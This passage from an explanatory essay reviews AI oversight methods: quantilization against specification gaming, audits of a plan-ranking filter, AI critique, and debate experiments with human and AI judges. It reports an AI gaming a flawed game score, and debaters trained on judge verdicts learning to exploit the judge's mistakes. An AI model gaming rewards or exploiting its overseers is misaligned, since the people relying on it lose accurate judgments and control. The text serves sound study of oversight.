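*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies a less obvious assumption in the proof, that the score can miss harms but not large benefits. Suppose that, of 100 ordinary plans, one has a hidden benefit of 100, another has a hidden harm of 100, and the rest have neither. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the harmful plan gets the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it every time. If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the base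 distribution keeps a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three computer games, using records of people playing them. Each game gave the programs a flawed score. In a game where a jointed figure had to hop forward, for example, the score rewarded leaning forward, and a program that maximized it made the figure lean until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated only the human games with the highest flawed scores. They beat the maximizing programs in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation of the players only in the hopping game. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including video pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

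These tests used game-playing programs, so using a quantilizer to fill a menu for a person remains a proposal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, from Google DeepMind, suggests that the benefits of this kind of limit are unlikely to justify the loss of performance on everything a system does.

A more selective approach is to penalize unusual options. The cautious scoring rule in *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for strange ones. But *when to use quantilization* warns that such penalties offer no guarantee when a system can search freely, because it still picks the option with the best total, and that option may hide unlimited harm. If the system only chooses among n ordinary drafts, the limit of n still applies.

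### Changing what is on the menu

The manager can also ask for a different menu. A "none of these" button works only if refusing is a practical option for her. If every refusal just produces four more plans, she may eventually accept a bad one. If she wrongly accepts a plan from 5% of bad menus, she has a 64% chance of accepting at least one bad plan over 20 such menus. It is safer for repeated refusals to lead to a different process, such as asking a colleague for ideas or keeping the present system. The button also doesn't show her what is missing from the menu, just as the branch for "all other problems" didn't show participants what was missing in the fault-tree experiment.

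The manager could check the filter by having the assistant replace the fourth plan with one drawn at random from the pool, without telling her which plan is random. This would barely reduce the value of the plan she chooses. If her judgement correlates 0.5 with the part of a plan's value that the score missed, she would get a plan worth about 2.40 standard deviations above average instead of 2.41, even if she never chose the random plan.

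Over many menus, her ratings of the random plans would show how much the filter helps. A random plan should be better than a given shortlisted one about 5% of the time if the score correlates 0.7 with true value, and about 26% of the time if the correlation is 0.3. In 20 menus, she should prefer the random plan to, say, the first shortlisted one about once in the first case and five times in the second. However, a poor filter will pass this test if her ratings have the same errors as the score.

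Reading a sample of rejected plans is a better way to find out what kinds of plan the filter removes. If 5% of the rejected plans include an interpreter, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one such plan, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. Reading 59 plans in full would take about ten hours, but one-line summaries may be enough to reveal the pattern. A person or program independent of the assistant's supplier should draw the sample. This method cannot reveal plans that the assistant never wrote.

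Telling the manager how large the pool is and how the filter ranks it has closer experimental support, from the hint in Enke's experiment and the plainly worded fund advertisements. But warnings about biased writing assistants did not work, so disclosure is more likely to help if it gives the manager something to do. If the menu is labelled "Ranked by predicted waiting time only", for example, she can look for harms to patients who stop coming. With a record of how past scores compared with results, she could correct the new scores, which she could not do from the size of the pool alone.

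She could also ask a rival company's assistant to score the same plans. If two scores each correlate 0.7 with true value and their errors are independent, their average correlates 0.81 with true value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both companies trained on similar data, the average correlates only 0.72, so the second score adds little.

### Having an AI criticise the options

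A second system can be more useful if it explains what is wrong with a plan. It might mention the patients who hang up, whom the manager never hears from.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing (2025)* tested whether people can judge answers to problems that an AI solves better than they do. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, a small AI model was right 46.1% of the time. People who critiqued its answers reached the right verdict 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued the model's own critiques did so 56.3% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 answers, in which case the first gain is only nine answers and could be chance. In some tests people also became faster and more confident at the later stages, but greater confidence is useful only if accuracy also rises.

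Criticism from an AI can also make people's judgements more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority (2026)*, four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is weak evidence because it comes from one paper and four readers, and they may have agreed more closely because the critique was informative. If the clinic wants four independent opinions of a plan, it should have the reviewers record their ratings before they see the critique.

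### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's false claims, so that the person can judge a question too hard for her to answer alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early success. The debaters had information that the judges lacked. People who read the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. But when judges had a single AI adviser, stronger advisers won more agreement and made judges less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias (2025)*.

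Later experiments tested people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, with help from either two copies of GPT-4o debating each other or one copy arguing for an assigned answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

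*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. Each person judged one case, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Accuracy of human judges | Before debate | After debate | Before hearing one adviser | After hearing one adviser |
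|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, a single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the person was right, with only 49% of people keeping their correct answer. Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, though not by much in absolute terms. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser.

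The gain in the newer study is larger, but the debate group's accuracy started below chance. The group's percentages imply that it had 92 people, too few for a final accuracy of 57.6% to be reliably better than guessing. The experiment is better evidence that debate corrects some false beliefs than that it makes people good judges of unfamiliar subjects.

Carro and colleagues also found two ways to make debate more reliable. Across their debate and group-discussion experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, so a clinic could act on confident verdicts and investigate the other cases further. Combining people's separate votes also helped. The accuracy of the combined votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people discuss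 the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI is riskier. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The comparison with a single adviser probably makes debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* points out that an adviser may be artificially weak if researchers make it defend an answer it would not have given. A real assistant would normally recommend the answer it rates highest. If that answer is right 90% of the time, a person would do better to accept it than to rely on a debate after which she chooses correctly 70% of the time. Debate is more valuable when nobody knows how far to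 trust the assistant, which is the usual reason for wanting oversight.

Debate is also less helpful when the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues cite work by Kenton and colleagues in which debate without that advantage in knowledge did not consistently beat letting AI judges answer directly. The clinic's assistants could argue usefully about published evidence on phone lines that the manager has not read, but they would have less to say about whether her own staff would accept evening shifts. They would also be arguing over the plans on the menu, so a better plan that the filter dropped would come up only if one of them had a reason to mention it.

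Training debaters on the judge's verdicts can again reward them for winning approval rather than for being right. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which such training, with a weaker AI as judge, improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another 2026 study, by Kenton and colleagues, found that models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models trained with a standard method that uses AI feedback.
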